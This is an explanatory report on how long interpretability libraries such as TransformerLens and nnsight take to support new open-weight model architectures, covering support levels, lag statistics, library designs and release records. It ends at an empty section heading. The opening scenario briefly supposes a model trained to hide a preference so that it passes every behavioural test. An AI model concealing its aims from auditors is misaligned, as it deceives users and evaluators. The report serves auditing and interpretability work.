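# How long interpretability libraries take to support new open-weight model architectures

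## What interpretability libraries do and what counts as support

Interpretability libraries are software packages that let a researcher read and change the values a language model computes while it runs. People outside the companies that train models use these libraries on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run within the terms of a licence. When a developer publishes a model with a new architecture (a new arrangement of computations, not just newly trained parameters), a library often needs extra code before it can handle the model in full, and that code can be slow to arrive. In the first two major versions of TransformerLens, one of the main libraries, support for new models "lagged behind the field" and requests for particular models kept piling up, according to *TransformerLens 3.0* by the library's primary maintainer, Larson (2026).

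Suppose a researcher at a consumer group downloads a model released last week. She wants to know whether its advice serves the user or favors the products of the company that trained it. Asking it questions gives her some evidence, but a model trained to hide a preference could pass every test she thinks of, so she wants to examine its computation. Her download consists mainly of a file of weights and a small settings file, `config.json`, both described in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. She tries to load the model in TransformerLens, which reads the name of the architecture from `config.json` and searches its registry for an adapter, code that maps that architecture's parts onto the library's common names. TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* describes this procedure. The model does not load because nobody has written an adapter for its architecture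 yet.

### What there is to look at inside a model

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It turns each input token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. For example, the small model GPT-2 turns the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into ten vectors, one per token, of 768 numbers each.

Most layers have two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: it consists of several heads working side by side, and each head computes how much every token should draw on each of the tokens before it. The feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that, leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer with input x computes

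x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

and hands x″ to the next layer. This running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the prediction.

An activation is any intermediate value the model computes for a particular input, so activations change from prompt to prompt, while the parameters stay the same. A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to one point in the model to read or replace the activation there. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* uses the name `blocks.5.hook_in` for the residual stream as it enters the sixth layer (counting starts at zero) and `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` for the attention weights of that layer's heads. One command runs the model on a prompt and returns the prediction and an activation cache, which is a stored copy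 of the activations at the hook points.

Researchers use this access in a few main ways. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to test whether they contain a given piece of information. A steering vector is a direction added to the residual stream to push the model's behaviour one way. Activation patching means copying an activation from one run into another to see whether the output changes. A feature dictionary is a large set of features trained for one model, used to break each activation down into the few features that are active. The usual kind is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from such features.

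### The libraries

TransformerLens, created by Neel Nanda, loads a language model and gives its internal values the same names regardless of architecture. According to its project page, users can store, edit or replace activations in more than 9,000 models from over 50 architecture families.

With nnsight, a researcher writes ordinary Python to read and edit a model's internal values, and the library executes that code as the model runs. It works with any model written in PyTorch, the standard framework for neural networks, and can send the same code to remote machines when the model is too large for the researcher's own.

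SAELens trains sparse autoencoders (SAEs), loads published ones, and helps analyse them. Its SAEs can take activations from TransformerLens, nnsight or plain PyTorch hooks, as long as the vectors have the right length (2,304 numbers for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model).

Most work with these libraries depends on a fourth, Hugging Face Transformers, which is an open-source collection of model code. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes it as the de facto repository for transformer implementations. People check a tool's outputs against a reference implementation, which is the Transformers version of the model or, if there is none, the developer's own code.

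The consumer researcher's failed load could therefore have started in Transformers, the underlying library. If her copy of Transformers is older than the model, she gets an error to the effect that Transformers "does not recognize this architecture". NVIDIA's training software runs into the same problem, and NVIDIA advises users to upgrade. Sometimes a load fails only because the model's settings file uses an outdated name for an architecture the library already handles. Commit notes in a copy of the TransformerLens repository on GitCode describe two old Google T5 models that failed the lookup for this reason. The fix was to register the outdated name as well.

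A model that a library fails to load can still be inspected. PyTorch has its own hooks, which a good programmer can attach by hand to any PyTorch model that runs. The programmer first has to find the model's parts, and Dumas notes that the layers are under `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 but under `model.model.layers` in Llama. The programmer also loses the library's tests and ready-made methods. Nakauchi (2026), in *Survey of tools for mechanistic interpretability of transformer language models*, recalls that analysing activations required advanced expertise before mature tools appeared. Missing support puts an auditor back in that position, which is a real setback, though a smaller one than having no access.

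### Five levels of support

Whether a library supports a model depends on what a researcher wants to do with it. For example, Dumas tested OpenAI's gpt-oss with nnterp, a wrapper that gives nnsight uniform names, and lists it in an appendix among the models that work. The same appendix lists access to its attention probabilities as still in progress. A researcher can therefore use nnterp to study gpt-oss's residual stream, but not yet to see what each head attends to.

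Five levels of support are enough to distinguish such cases. The table lists the consumer researcher's questions and the minimum level needed to answer each one.

| Level | What the tool does | A question she can answer at this level but not below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loads the model, with outputs that match the reference implementation | Does the copy in the tool give the same word probabilities as the model people run? |
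| 2 | Reads activations | When the model compares two products, do its activations carry the fact that its developer sells one of them, even if the answer never mentions it? |
| 3 | Changes activations | Does the slant in the advice go away when she removes that information? |
| 4 | Analyses individual heads or experts | Which attention heads bring the developer's name to the place where the recommendation forms? |
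| 5 | Has a trained feature dictionary | What else is active in the slanted answers that she had not thought to look for? |

The experts at level 4 are the feed-forward blocks in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models such as gpt-oss, where a router sends each token to a few of many such blocks. The dictionary at level 5 gives the auditor a list of candidates, some of which she may never have considered, whereas a probe tests for something she has already named.

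To reach Level 1, a model must do more than start up. Around the time of TransformerLens 2.0, a user filed a bug report titled "Mixtral generates nonsense" (Mixtral is an MoE model from the French company Mistral), which drew 42 comments. Another user reported that Llama 3 gave different outputs in TransformerLens and in Hugging Face's code. Both reports appear in Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests*. Anything a researcher found inside TransformerLens's copies of these models might have been true only of the faulty copy and not of the original model.

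"Matching" also needs a tolerance, because requiring identical numbers would fail a copy that is sound for most purposes. In an MoE model, a rounding difference too small to matter elsewhere can make the router choose a different expert, and the error then grows. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the error in the final scores has a standard deviation of around 0.002 for Mixtral at half precision, on the library's older loading path.

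The levels are only roughly in order. An SAE needs only activations of the right length, so someone can train one for a model (level 5) before any tool gives access to the model's individual experts (level 4). Recording each level separately is therefore safer than giving a model one overall grade.

Another gap affects all five levels. Many people run a quantised build, a copy stored at lower numerical precision so that it fits on an ordinary computer. TransformerLens requires full-precision weights, and the program that compiles its list of models, documented in TransformerLens' *HuggingFace Model Scraper*, drops the common quantised formats. An auditor can therefore reach level 4 on the original weights without examining the exact copy someone runs on their laptop.

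### Support lag

For a given model, tool and level k, the support lag is

L(k) = R(k) − W

where W is the date on which the developer published the weights and R(k) is the date of the tool's first usable release at level k. "Usable" means that a researcher can install the release and get to that level without repairing it first.

If a new model reuses an architecture that the tool already handles, R(k) comes before W and the lag counts as zero. Such models are common. TransformerLens 3.0 launched with 48 architectures covering about 9,000 models, so in an average over models, thousands of fine-tuned variants with zero lag would obscure the few architectures that were slow to gain support. It makes more sense to measure lag per architecture, starting from the first model that used it.

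Even for one architecture, the lag depends on which kind of support is measured. In a hypothetical example, an MoE model's weights come out on 1 March. By 5 April a contributor has added an adapter to the library's development branch, where code changes collect before a release. The adapter can read and change activations, and it passes its tests on a miniature model with the same architecture. The next release, on 10 May, includes the adapter. On 19 June someone with enough memory to run the full-size model confirms that its outputs match. A release on 28 August adds access to individual experts. By 30 September nobody has published a feature dictionary for the model.

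| What counts as support | Date | Support lag |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3, on the development branch | 5 April | 35 days |
| Level 3, in a published release | 10 May | 70 days |
| Level 3, in a release checked on the full-size model | 19 June | 110 days |
| Level 4, in a published release | 28 August | 180 days |
| Level 5 | not by 30 September | more than 213 days |

The lag for a single model can be quoted as 35 days, which suggests that the tools keep up, or as 213 days and rising, which suggests that they don't. A lag figure therefore means little unless the level of support and the counting rule are stated. "Support lag" on its own refers to the lag for the published release, since that is what most outside auditors install.

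The other two rules also matter in practice. Larson wrote in the announcement of 17 April 2026 that the contents of version 3.0 would not surprise anyone who had followed the development branch, so those users had the new system earlier than people who waited for the release. On size, TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* has contributors check an adapter on the smallest available variants, preferably of 7 billion parameters or fewer. According to the commit notes on GitCode, an adapter for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-MoE reproduced a tiny test model's scores exactly, while the 35-billion-parameter models stayed at "status 0", pending bigger hardware. The tiny test is good evidence that the contributor connected the parts correctly, but it cannot show that the full model fits in the memory of an auditor's computer, or that its outputs still match at the lower precision she may need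 to make it fit.

Outsiders are probably weakest at this last step. Fiotto-Kaufman et al. surveyed the machine-learning literature in *NNsight and NDIF* and found a growing gap in the study of large models' internals.

Support can also break after the first usable release. Version 4.54 of Transformers changed the format of the results that Llama and Qwen layers return, which, according to Dumas, caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. The support lag records only when access began, so it doesn't capture such interruptions.

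### Models that never gain support

Some architectures have no R(k) because no release has reached level k for them. TransformerLens keeps a file of these gaps, ranked by each architecture's estimated relevance. The list is incomplete because the scan that produces it skips models with fewer than 500 downloads by default.

A model that still has no support should be recorded with a minimum lag rather than left out. If it came out 300 days ago, its lag is more than 300 days. Statisticians call this kind of observation right-censored.

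Another example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Of five new architectures, three gain level 3 after 20, 40 and 90 days, an average of 50 days. The other two have been out for 60 and 300 days and have no support so far. If both gained support today, the average over all five would be (20 + 40 + 90 + 60 + 300) / 5 = 102 days. That is the lowest the full average can be, and it is more than twice the average of the three known lags.

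The mean itself stays unknown until the last architecture gains support, which may never happen. The median is easier to recover. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, tracks the share still waiting and updates it each time an architecture gains support:

- On day 20, one of five gains support, which leaves 4/5 waiting.
- On day 40, one of the remaining four does, and the share falls to 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5.
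- On day 60, the newer unsupported architecture drops out of the count, because nobody can yet observe what happens to it after that.
- On day 90, one of the remaining two gains support, and the share falls to 3/5 × 1/2 = 3/10.

The share of architectures still waiting for support first drops below half on day 90, so the estimated median lag is 90 days. The median for the three supported architectures alone is 40 days. Five cases are far too few for a firm estimate, and the method assumes that the architecture now at day 60 is as likely to gain support as the others were at day 60. If recent architectures are harder to support than older ones, the 90-day estimate is too low.

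Leaving out unsupported architectures also distorts any trend over time. An architecture released 60 days ago can be included in the average lag only if it gained support within those 60 days, whereas one released three years ago can be included even if support took two years. A table of only supported models would therefore tend to show lags shrinking towards the present even if the maintainers had not become any faster.

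## Library designs and the work a new architecture requires

Part of the support lag is the time it takes to write code for the new architecture, and the amount of code depends on the library's design. PyTorch models consist of named parts called modules, such as a layer or a single weight matrix, and each model family has its own names for them. A library either translates those names into common ones or leaves that to the user.

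A researcher might want the residual stream after layer 10 (the eleventh) in GPT-2 and then in Llama. Hugging Face's code gives that layer a different name in each model and, as of Transformers 4.54, returns its output in a different form. The table shows the code she would write. HookedTransformer is the loading system of TransformerLens 1.x and 2.x, and TransformerBridge is its successor in version 3.0.

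| Design | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| HookedTransformer | `cache["blocks.10.hook_resid_post"]` | the same |
| TransformerBridge | `cache["blocks.10.hook_out"]` | the same |
| nnsight | `model.transformer.h[10].output[0].save()` | `model.model.layers[10].output.save()` |
| nnterp, on top of nnsight | `model.layers_output[10].save()` | the same |
| Plain PyTorch hooks | `model.transformer.h[10].register_forward_hook(f)` | `model.model.layers[10].register_forward_hook(f)` |

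If the two cells match, someone has already mapped both architectures to one name; otherwise, each researcher has to look up the names, which can be misleading. For example, TransformerLens' *HuggingFace Model Analysis Guide* gives four common names for the matrix that combines the attention heads' results. One of them, `c_proj`, is also a name for the last matrix of the feed-forward block, and GPT-2 uses it for both.

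### HookedTransformer: rewriting every model

HookedTransformer was a single implementation of the transformer, and contributors had to fit every supported model into it. Adding an architecture meant reimplementing its forward pass (the code that turns the input into predictions) inside the library, according to TransformerLens's documentation for users moving to version 3.

The contributor also had to convert the weights. GPT-2 stores the weights for queries, keys and values, the three kinds of vector used in attention, in one matrix. Llama has a separate matrix for each kind, and TransformerLens uses a separate matrix for each kind in each head. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 heads, the conversion splits a 768 × 2,304 matrix into 36 matrices of 768 × 64. If the contributor mixes up the pieces, the model still loads because the shapes match, but its predictions are wrong.

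OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has many small differences that a contributor could miss. According to the commit notes in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, contributors to OLMo's mixture-of-experts version added a normalisation of the queries and keys, corrected the type of normalisation elsewhere and stopped the library from adding a special token to the start of each prompt. They then had to fix support for OLMo 2, which normalises after attention and after the feed-forward block, whereas most models normalise before each.

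Larson calls adding models the "single biggest pain point" of versions 1.x and 2.x, and says the library lagged behind the field as a result. But the design gave the maintainers control of every line of the forward pass, so they could put a hook anywhere in it, including places where Hugging Face's code has no module.

### TransformerBridge: keeping the original model

The project asked for money to replace this system. The request, Manifund's *transformerlens bridge funding*, held out the prospect of using any architecture "by configuring one file". The result was TransformerBridge, which runs Hugging Face's own model and puts common names on top. Loading a model takes four steps:

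1. The bridge selects the adapter that matches the class name in `config.json`, such as `LlamaForCausalLM`. The consumer researcher's load failed at this step.
2. It loads the model in Hugging Face's code and translates the settings. For example, `hidden_size`, the length of the residual stream vector, becomes `d_model`.
3. It maps the components. The adapter for Llama pairs the common name `blocks` with `model.layers`, and the one for GPT-2 pairs it with `transformer.h`.
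4. It registers hooks where values enter and leave each component, so that `blocks.10.hook_out` returns whatever comes out of layer 10 in the original model.

Most of a contributor's work goes into the third step. The standard mapping for Llama in TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* has 16 entries, from the token embedding to the final conversion into scores. The GPT-2 mapping has 13, partly because queries, keys and values share an entry.

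The TransformerLens guide says almost every new model is a variant of an existing pattern, so it tells contributors to copy the closest adapter and change what differs. Finding the differences is the slow part. The contributor reads every forward function in Hugging Face's file for the model and notes the order of operations, which matrices have a bias and "anything that looks weird". According to the guide, contributors waste the most time by coding before they understand the architecture. Many of the differences that cause mistakes are small. For example, the final normalisation may be at `model.norm` in one family and at `model.final_layernorm` in another. The adapter fits in one file, as hoped in the funding request, but the contributor also has to register it in three others and write tests.

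EXAONE, a model family from LG AI Research, was fairly easy to support. Its module names resemble GPT-2's, except that attention is nested one level deeper and the feed-forward block uses different names. According to the commit notes, existing components could handle all of it. A model whose forward function differs fundamentally from all existing components needs a new one with its own tests, which takes much more work than listing module names.

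AI models now do some of this work. Larson announced a tool that would have Anthropic's Claude draft an adapter from the architecture's name, as a step towards possibly automating the job. The commit notes list Claude Fable 5 as co-author of adapters for more than ten architectures in a single batch. If that continues, checking the mapping on full-size models may replace writing it as the main delay.

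Contributors also don't have to wait for a new TransformerLens release, because the library accepts adapters from separate packages. A developer or an audit group can publish an adapter, and users only have to install it. This could considerably shorten the lag for the consumer researcher whose model failed to load, if she or someone else can write the adapter.

### nnsight and nnterp

nnsight doesn't need an adapter. It wraps every module in a PyTorch model, under the name the developer gave it, and exposes the module's inputs, outputs and gradients, as Fiotto-Kaufman et al. describe. The consumer researcher could therefore open her new model as soon as Transformers can run it, print the list of modules and start work.

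A change of model breaks her analysis code instead. To move from GPT-2 to Llama in the table, she has to change the path to the layer and drop the `[0]`, which is easy to overlook. GPT-2's layer returns a tuple whose first item is the residual stream for all the prompts in the batch, so `[0]` selects the whole residual stream. Llama's layer used to do the same, but since Transformers 4.54 it has returned the residual stream on its own, so `[0]` selects only the first prompt.

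NNsight's quick reference for GPT-2 includes a line ending in `output[0][:] = 0`, which sets a layer's output to zero. Suppose a researcher uses the same line on Llama with a batch of eight prompts. Before the change in format, the line zeroed the layer's output for all eight. After the change, it zeroes only the first prompt's output and gives no error message, which is the kind of silent bug that Dumas reported. The average effect shrinks to about an eighth of its former size, and the researcher may conclude that the layer hardly matters.

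nnterp removes both differences. For GPT-2 it applies a short dictionary that renames `h` to `layers`, `attn` to `self_attn` and `transformer.ln_f` to `ln_final`. Its `layers_output` always returns the residual stream itself, whether the layer hands back a tuple or not. On loading a model, nnterp also tests that the outputs have the expected shapes and that interventions change the predictions. Dumas writes that these tests caught the change in Transformers 4.54 on the first day.

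If the automatic renaming fails, the user can supply the names, and Dumas's example needs only six. The user can also list several alternatives for one part, such as `ffn`, `feed_forward` and `mlp_block`, as nnterp's *Adding Support for Your Model* shows. Dumas says that an unfamiliar architecture is probably working if it loads and passes the tests, but he describes the tests as sanity checks, not guarantees.

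The common names cover less of a model than TransformerLens's do. In the 2025 paper, they don't give access to queries, keys and values, the feed-forward block's intermediate values, or the router's scores in mixture-of-experts models, all of which Dumas leaves for future work. Researchers who need these use nnsight directly, with the model's own names.

### Plain PyTorch hooks

Without a library, the researcher writes each hook function herself (`f` in the table) and must remove it after the run. If she forgets, it also affects her next run.

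Fiotto-Kaufman et al. wrote the same intervention in six lines with plain hooks and in three with nnsight. It set three neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B to 10 while the model completed "The truth is the", which inverted the meaning of the output (producing "lie", for example). The difference is small for a single intervention, but with plain hooks every further access point needs its own function.

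The steering-vectors library automates the search for the right module. A LessWrong post, *auto matching hidden layers in pytorch llms*, explains the method, which is to list all the module names and guess which pattern marks the layers. This relies on every model being a series of layers that each contain attention and a feed-forward block. Hybrid models such as IBM's Bamba don't have this structure. Some of Bamba's layers use attention and others use Mamba-2, a state-space method for carrying information between tokens, so a pattern for attention modules matches only some of the layers.

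### Computations that renaming cannot expose

Developers write many steps as ordinary lines of code inside a module's forward function. These steps aren't modules and have no names, so adapters can't map them and hooks can't attach to them.

The first addition in a layer, x′ = x + attention(x), is a step of this kind. In Llama, a researcher can read x′ where it enters the next module, `post_attention_layernorm`. If she tries to replace it with some other vector y at that point, however, she gets the wrong result. The layer has already set aside a copy of x′ for its second addition, so it computes

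x″ = x′ + feedforward(y)

when she wanted y + feedforward(y). What works is to replace the output of the attention module with y − x, because x + (y − x) = y. She can work this out only by reading the forward function, which is the work a common interface should have saved her. TransformerBridge's documentation is confusing on exactly this point: TransformerLens lists `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` once as the residual stream after attention and once as the output of attention, two quantities that differ by x.

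HookedTransformer had its own loop for running the layers in order, but TransformerBridge uses Hugging Face's loop, so it cannot start a run from a middle layer. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* rejects two workarounds: patching Hugging Face's code, which would be fragile across versions, and skipping layers by raising errors, which would corrupt the model's state.

A shared name can also refer to different things in different models. In the mode that imitates HookedTransformer, several hooks return the residual stream before normalisation, but in OLMo 2 and other models that normalise afterwards, they return the residual stream after attention. Code that compares OLMo 2 with Llama at one of these hooks would compare two different points in the layer without raising an error.

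Libraries have two ways to reach steps that have no module of their own. One is to read variables inside the forward function while it runs, which nnsight can do. nnterp gets attention probabilities this way, but the user has to switch to a slower version of attention. Dumas warns that the method may break if Hugging Face just renames the variable.

The other is to recompute the step inside the library, which brings back the weakness of HookedTransformer on a smaller scale. FalconMamba, a state-space model from the Technology Innovation Institute, has the same module names as the earlier Mamba, so its adapter could reuse Mamba's entire mapping. But FalconMamba applies an extra normalisation inside its state-space component. This step has no parameters of its own, so comparing module names would not reveal it. TransformerLens's optional recomputation of that component had to include the step.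 According to the commit notes, leaving it out in a test raised the mismatch with the original from about 0.0000002 to more than 0.001.

### When Transformers itself changes

TransformerBridge, nnsight and nnterp run Hugging Face's code for these language models, as do most people who use plain hooks. An update to Transformers can therefore break their code for a model that hasn't changed. HookedTransformer was less exposed because it had its own forward pass, but it still depended on Hugging Face for settings and weights.

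Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) announced the first major version in five years, by which time the library had grown from 40 architectures to more than 400. The final version came out on 26 January 2026, the date in Hugging Face's *release notes* (2026). Several of the changes in Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes* affect interpretability code:

- A setting for how the model encodes word positions, `config.rope_theta`, moved to another place, and code that looks for it in the old one fails.
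- The text part of a model that also takes images is no longer available at `model.language_model`, only at `model.model.language_model`. An adapter or script with the old path finds nothing there.
- Models now load at the precision in which their developer saved them. Before, they loaded at 32 bits by default, so an unchanged script may return less precise activations without any error.
- Hugging Face removed a feature for switching off individual attention heads, which only a few old models still supported.

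The TransformerLens maintainers had to change the library before users could move to version 5. The commit notes describe a helper that finds the position settings in either format, changes to the code that turns tokens back into text, and new test values for mixture-of-experts routers, which now return their scores in a more compact form.

Version 5 also changed which parts of these models researchers can hook. Published weights commonly keep each expert separate. According to VeOmni's *Transformers v5 MoE Weight Loading*, Transformers 5 fuses the experts in each Qwen3-MoE layer into two large blocks of numbers. This suits the faster batched calculation Hugging Face introduced, but a researcher who wants to hook a single expert no longer has a module for it.

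Staying on the old version is a poor option for someone who studies new models. The *Transformers 5.0 Migration Guide* for LMMs Engine, a training framework for multimodal models, lists Qwen3.5 as requiring Transformers 5.3 or later and LLaVA-OneVision1.5 as running only on versions below 5.0. A researcher who wanted to compare the two in that framework would need two separate installations.

Hugging Face also promised minor releases every week instead of every five weeks, so that users get new models sooner. Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) dates version 5.22.0 to 29 October 2026, which implies an average of one minor release every 12 or 13 days. This is slower than promised but almost three times the old pace. Interpretability libraries therefore get the underlying model code sooner, but they also have to deal with more updates that can break something.

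New model code has also become easier to contribute. Hugging Face's *The Transformers Library* sets a goal of cutting a typical contribution from 2,000–10,000 lines to about 400–600. For Qwen3, contributors wrote 200 lines, and Hugging Face's tools used them to generate a file of about 1,200. Models that reuse existing parts this way will probably also keep more of the existing names, which should make their adapters easier to write.

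### Who does the work

A library with a common interface needs an adapter for each new architecture, after which everyone can reuse their analysis code. Wrapping the model directly gives users early access, but each user must adapt their own code to the architecture.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a contributor needs four days to write an adapter, and the release that includes it comes three weeks later. A researcher who works directly in nnsight needs half a day to find the module names and change her code. If 40 researchers study the model, direct wrapping takes them 20 days of work in total, compared with four for the adapter. But the first of them has results on the first day, whereas she would wait 25 days for the adapter. With direct wrapping, each of the 40 could make a mistake like the stray `[0]`. A mistake in an adapter affects everyone who uses it, but the maintainers can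 correct it for all of them at once.

The balance also depends on the question. To read or change the residual stream (levels 2 and 3), the consumer researcher needs little more than the location of the layers, and half a day may well be enough. To find which attention heads carry the developer's name to the recommendation (level 4), she also needs the queries, keys, values and attention probabilities, each in the right layout. Finding and checking all of those is much of the work of writing an adapter.

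## Release records: how long support took

Some well-known models had no adapter for more than a year, although a contributor may need only a few days to write one. Difficult architectures caused part of the delay, but a shortage of contributors probably caused more of it.

Calculating a support lag requires two dates, and the date of support is usually easier to find. piwheels' *transformer-lens*, an entry in an archive of Python packages, lists the release dates of most TransformerLens versions up to June 2025. Safety's *Transformer-lens*, a security company's copy of the changelog, lists the models each version added. The evidence for version 3 comes from the library's documentation and code repository.

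The publication date of the weights is often harder to establish. Some developers put the month in the model's name, as in Mistral-Nemo-Base-2407, which dates from July 2024. For other models, the Transformers release notes show that the model was public by a certain day. In the table, "by" marks the latest possible date and "from" the earliest. A cell reads "not found" if no record establishes a date.

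| Model family | Weights published | In Transformers | In TransformerLens | Support lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | not found | not found | 8 July 2024 | apparently weeks |
| Llama 3.1 | not found | not found | 22 October 2024 | at least 25 days |
| Mistral Nemo | July 2024 | not found | 22 October 2024 | about 3 months |
| Qwen2.5-VL | not found | not found | from 7 July 2026 | over a year |
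| Gemma 3 | by 12 March 2025 | about 12 March 2025 | by 29 May 2026 | at most about 15 months |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | March 2025 | not found | from 7 July 2026 | at least 15 months |
| Llama 4 | not found | not found | from 7 July 2026 | over a year |
| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2025 | by 29 May 2026 | at most 297 days |
| Qwen3-VL | by 4 October 2025 | by 4 October 2025 | from 7 July 2026 | at least 276 days |
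| MiniMax-M2 | not found | not found | from 7 July 2026 | not found |
| Qwen3.5-MoE | not found | not found | from 7 July 2026 | not found |
| Gemma 4 | by 3 April 2026 | by 3 April 2026 | from 23 June 2026 | at least 81 days |

All the adapters dated "from 7 July 2026" arrived in one pull request, a proposed code change that maintainers review before merging. It includes the results of a scan made that day, so the maintainers cannot have merged it earlier. On 4 September, the TransformerLens repository listing showed the merge as one month old. Merging only puts an adapter on the development branch, so the actual support lags are longer than these minimums.

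The maximums for Gemma 3 and gpt-oss may be far too high. TransformerLens' documentation of 29 May 2026, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*, lists both adapters, so they existed by then, but it doesn't show when they first worked.

Even with these gaps, the waits vary widely. Support took more than nine months for at least four of the twelve families (Qwen2.5-VL, Mistral Small 3.1, Llama 4 and Qwen3-VL), and all four take images as well as text. A table of only text models from 2024 would show waits of weeks or a few months, while one of only vision-language models from 2025 would show waits of about a year. An average over the twelve would therefore mostly reflect how many of each kind the table happens to include.

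### Text models in 2024

Gemma 2 had one of the shortest waits for support. TransformerLens added it in version 2.2.0 on 8 July 2024, apparently within weeks of the model's release. Neel Nanda, the library's creator, wrote the code. He leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemma, so he had a reason to add it quickly. Version 2.3.0 added the smaller Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen2 on 31 July.

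The library added support for Meta's Llama 3.2 in version 2.7.0, on 27 September 2024, but didn't support the older Llama 3.1 until version 2.8.0, 25 days later. Adding Llama 3.1 required little more than new configuration entries, because the library already handled the Llama architecture. According to the changelog at Safety, Bryce Meyer, the maintainer at the time, had added Llama 3.2. Llama 3.1 wasn't supported until a volunteer who had never contributed to the library before added it.

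First-time contributors often added support for new models. They added Qwen2 and Mistral Nemo, and TransformerLens' *Releases* page also lists Qwen2.5 and the vision-language model LLaVA as first-time contributions. A model gained support when somebody who wanted to study it also knew how to add it. Two similar models can therefore have very different lags for reasons unrelated to their architecture.

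The first version that lists a model isn't always the first usable one. Version 2.8.0 had the wrong value for a setting that Llama 3.1 uses to encode word positions, and the correction came four days later. The library added Llama 3.3 to its list on 31 December 2024, but version 2.15.0, released 51 days later, still included a fix for compatibility with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model.

Llama 2 had a larger problem, with scores that could be off by about 1 until version 1.11.0 (29 November 2023), according to the older changelog entries at Safety. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so raising one token's score by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7. That version reduced the errors to around 0.0001. Because level 1 requires matching outputs, Llama 2's support effectively began with that version.

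### The long waits of 2025 and 2026

Meyer wrote in the notes for version 2.10.0, released on 14 December 2024, that it would probably be the last big update of the 2.x series. The maintainers were turning to TransformerBridge, and version 3.0 came out 16 months later, on 17 April 2026. Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3.1, Llama 4, gpt-oss and Qwen3-VL all appeared between the two releases.

The old system still gained some models. Phi-4 and LLaVA arrived early in 2025, and the documentation included a weight converter for Qwen3 by 11 February 2026, as the sidebar of TransformerLens' *Gallery* shows. But anyone who reimplemented a model in HookedTransformer at that point was writing code for a system that the maintainers planned to replace, which must have made the work less attractive, especially for a complicated model such as Llama 4.

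TransformerLens took a long time to support some models that were easy to add. VaultGemma, for example, is a text-only variant of Gemma 2 that leaves out two of the normalisation steps in each layer. It was in Transformers 4.57.0 by 4 October 2025, according to NewReleases' *New model additions*. TransformerLens had supported Gemma 2 since 2024, but it added an adapter for VaultGemma at least 276 days after the model arrived in Transformers. Support for Ministral 3, whose model names include the date 2512 (December 2025), took at least six months, even though its adapter reuses all of the existing Mistral adapter.

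Qwen3.5 is a similar case. The TransformerLens documentation (*transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.qwen3_5 module*) included an adapter for its ordinary version by 18 April 2026, the day after TransformerLens 3.0 came out. The adapter for the mixture-of-experts version followed at least 80 days later, although contributors could assemble it from parts the library already had.

Work on Gemma 4 support started fairly soon, but it took time. Hugging Face supported the model by 3 April 2026 and described its architecture as "mostly the same" as in earlier Gemma versions, according to NewReleases' *Release v5.5.0*. An adapter has to handle the differences. In some Gemma 4 models, certain layers have no keys and values of their own and reuse those from other layers. Only one of the models uses a mixture of experts.

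By mid-June, two contributors had written separate Gemma 4 adapters. Jonah Larson, the current maintainer, asked huseyincavusbi, who wrote *Feat/gemma4 adapters*, to build on the other contributor's version, and remarked that there were "more moving parts here than anticipated". On 22 June, huseyincavusbi resubmitted the combined work. Larson reviewed it the same day and noticed that the model fell into loops such as "image image image" on simple prompts. He asked for a run of the 31-billion-parameter model in Hugging Face's own code to show whether the adapter or the generation settings caused the loops.

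The pull request was still open on 23 June, 81 days after Gemma 4's first documented appearance in Transformers. The large July pull request builds on a Gemma 4 adapter, so one had reached the development branch by early September.

### Maintainers and money

For most of this period, TransformerLens depended on one principal developer at a time. Nanda wrote the library after leaving Anthropic, frustrated by the state of open-source tools. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer recounts taking over as part-time primary maintainer in April 2024 and clearing a backlog of pull requests. piwheels lists 19 versions from 2.0.0, at the end of May, to the end of December.

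In 2025, Meyer sought funding for TransformerBridge on Manifund, a site where donors fund public-interest projects. He requested $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would have paid for him to manage the library through the rest of the year. Nanda had suggested that he apply, and funded the two months. One supporter pointed out that more than 500 public code repositories relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta's researchers and the AI evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research.

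Meyer later reported that donors had funded full-time development until the end of 2025. A beta version was out by then, with what he called "hypothetical support" for almost 5,000 models, compared with 200 in the old system. He and his collaborators decided to keep it in beta until it covered everything the old version did. The funding request had allowed two months to reach the beta stage, but the whole redesign took more than a year.

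Meyer then needed to step back. Larson, a software engineer who had started contributing in the autumn of 2025, became primary maintainer in February 2026, and his first priority was to finish version 3.0. So for more than a year, the people best able to add new models spent much of their time on version 3.0. Nobody recorded why Llama 4 in particular had to wait, so the evidence that this work delayed it is circumstantial. But easy models waited as long as hard ones, which fits this explanation better than a purely technical one.

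More money for the old system might have shortened the waits in 2025, but each new architecture would still have needed its own reimplementation. The donors instead funded a design that makes every later adapter easier to write. Meanwhile, researchers who wanted to use a 2025 vision-language model in TransformerLens that year had to wait.

### The July 2026 sweep

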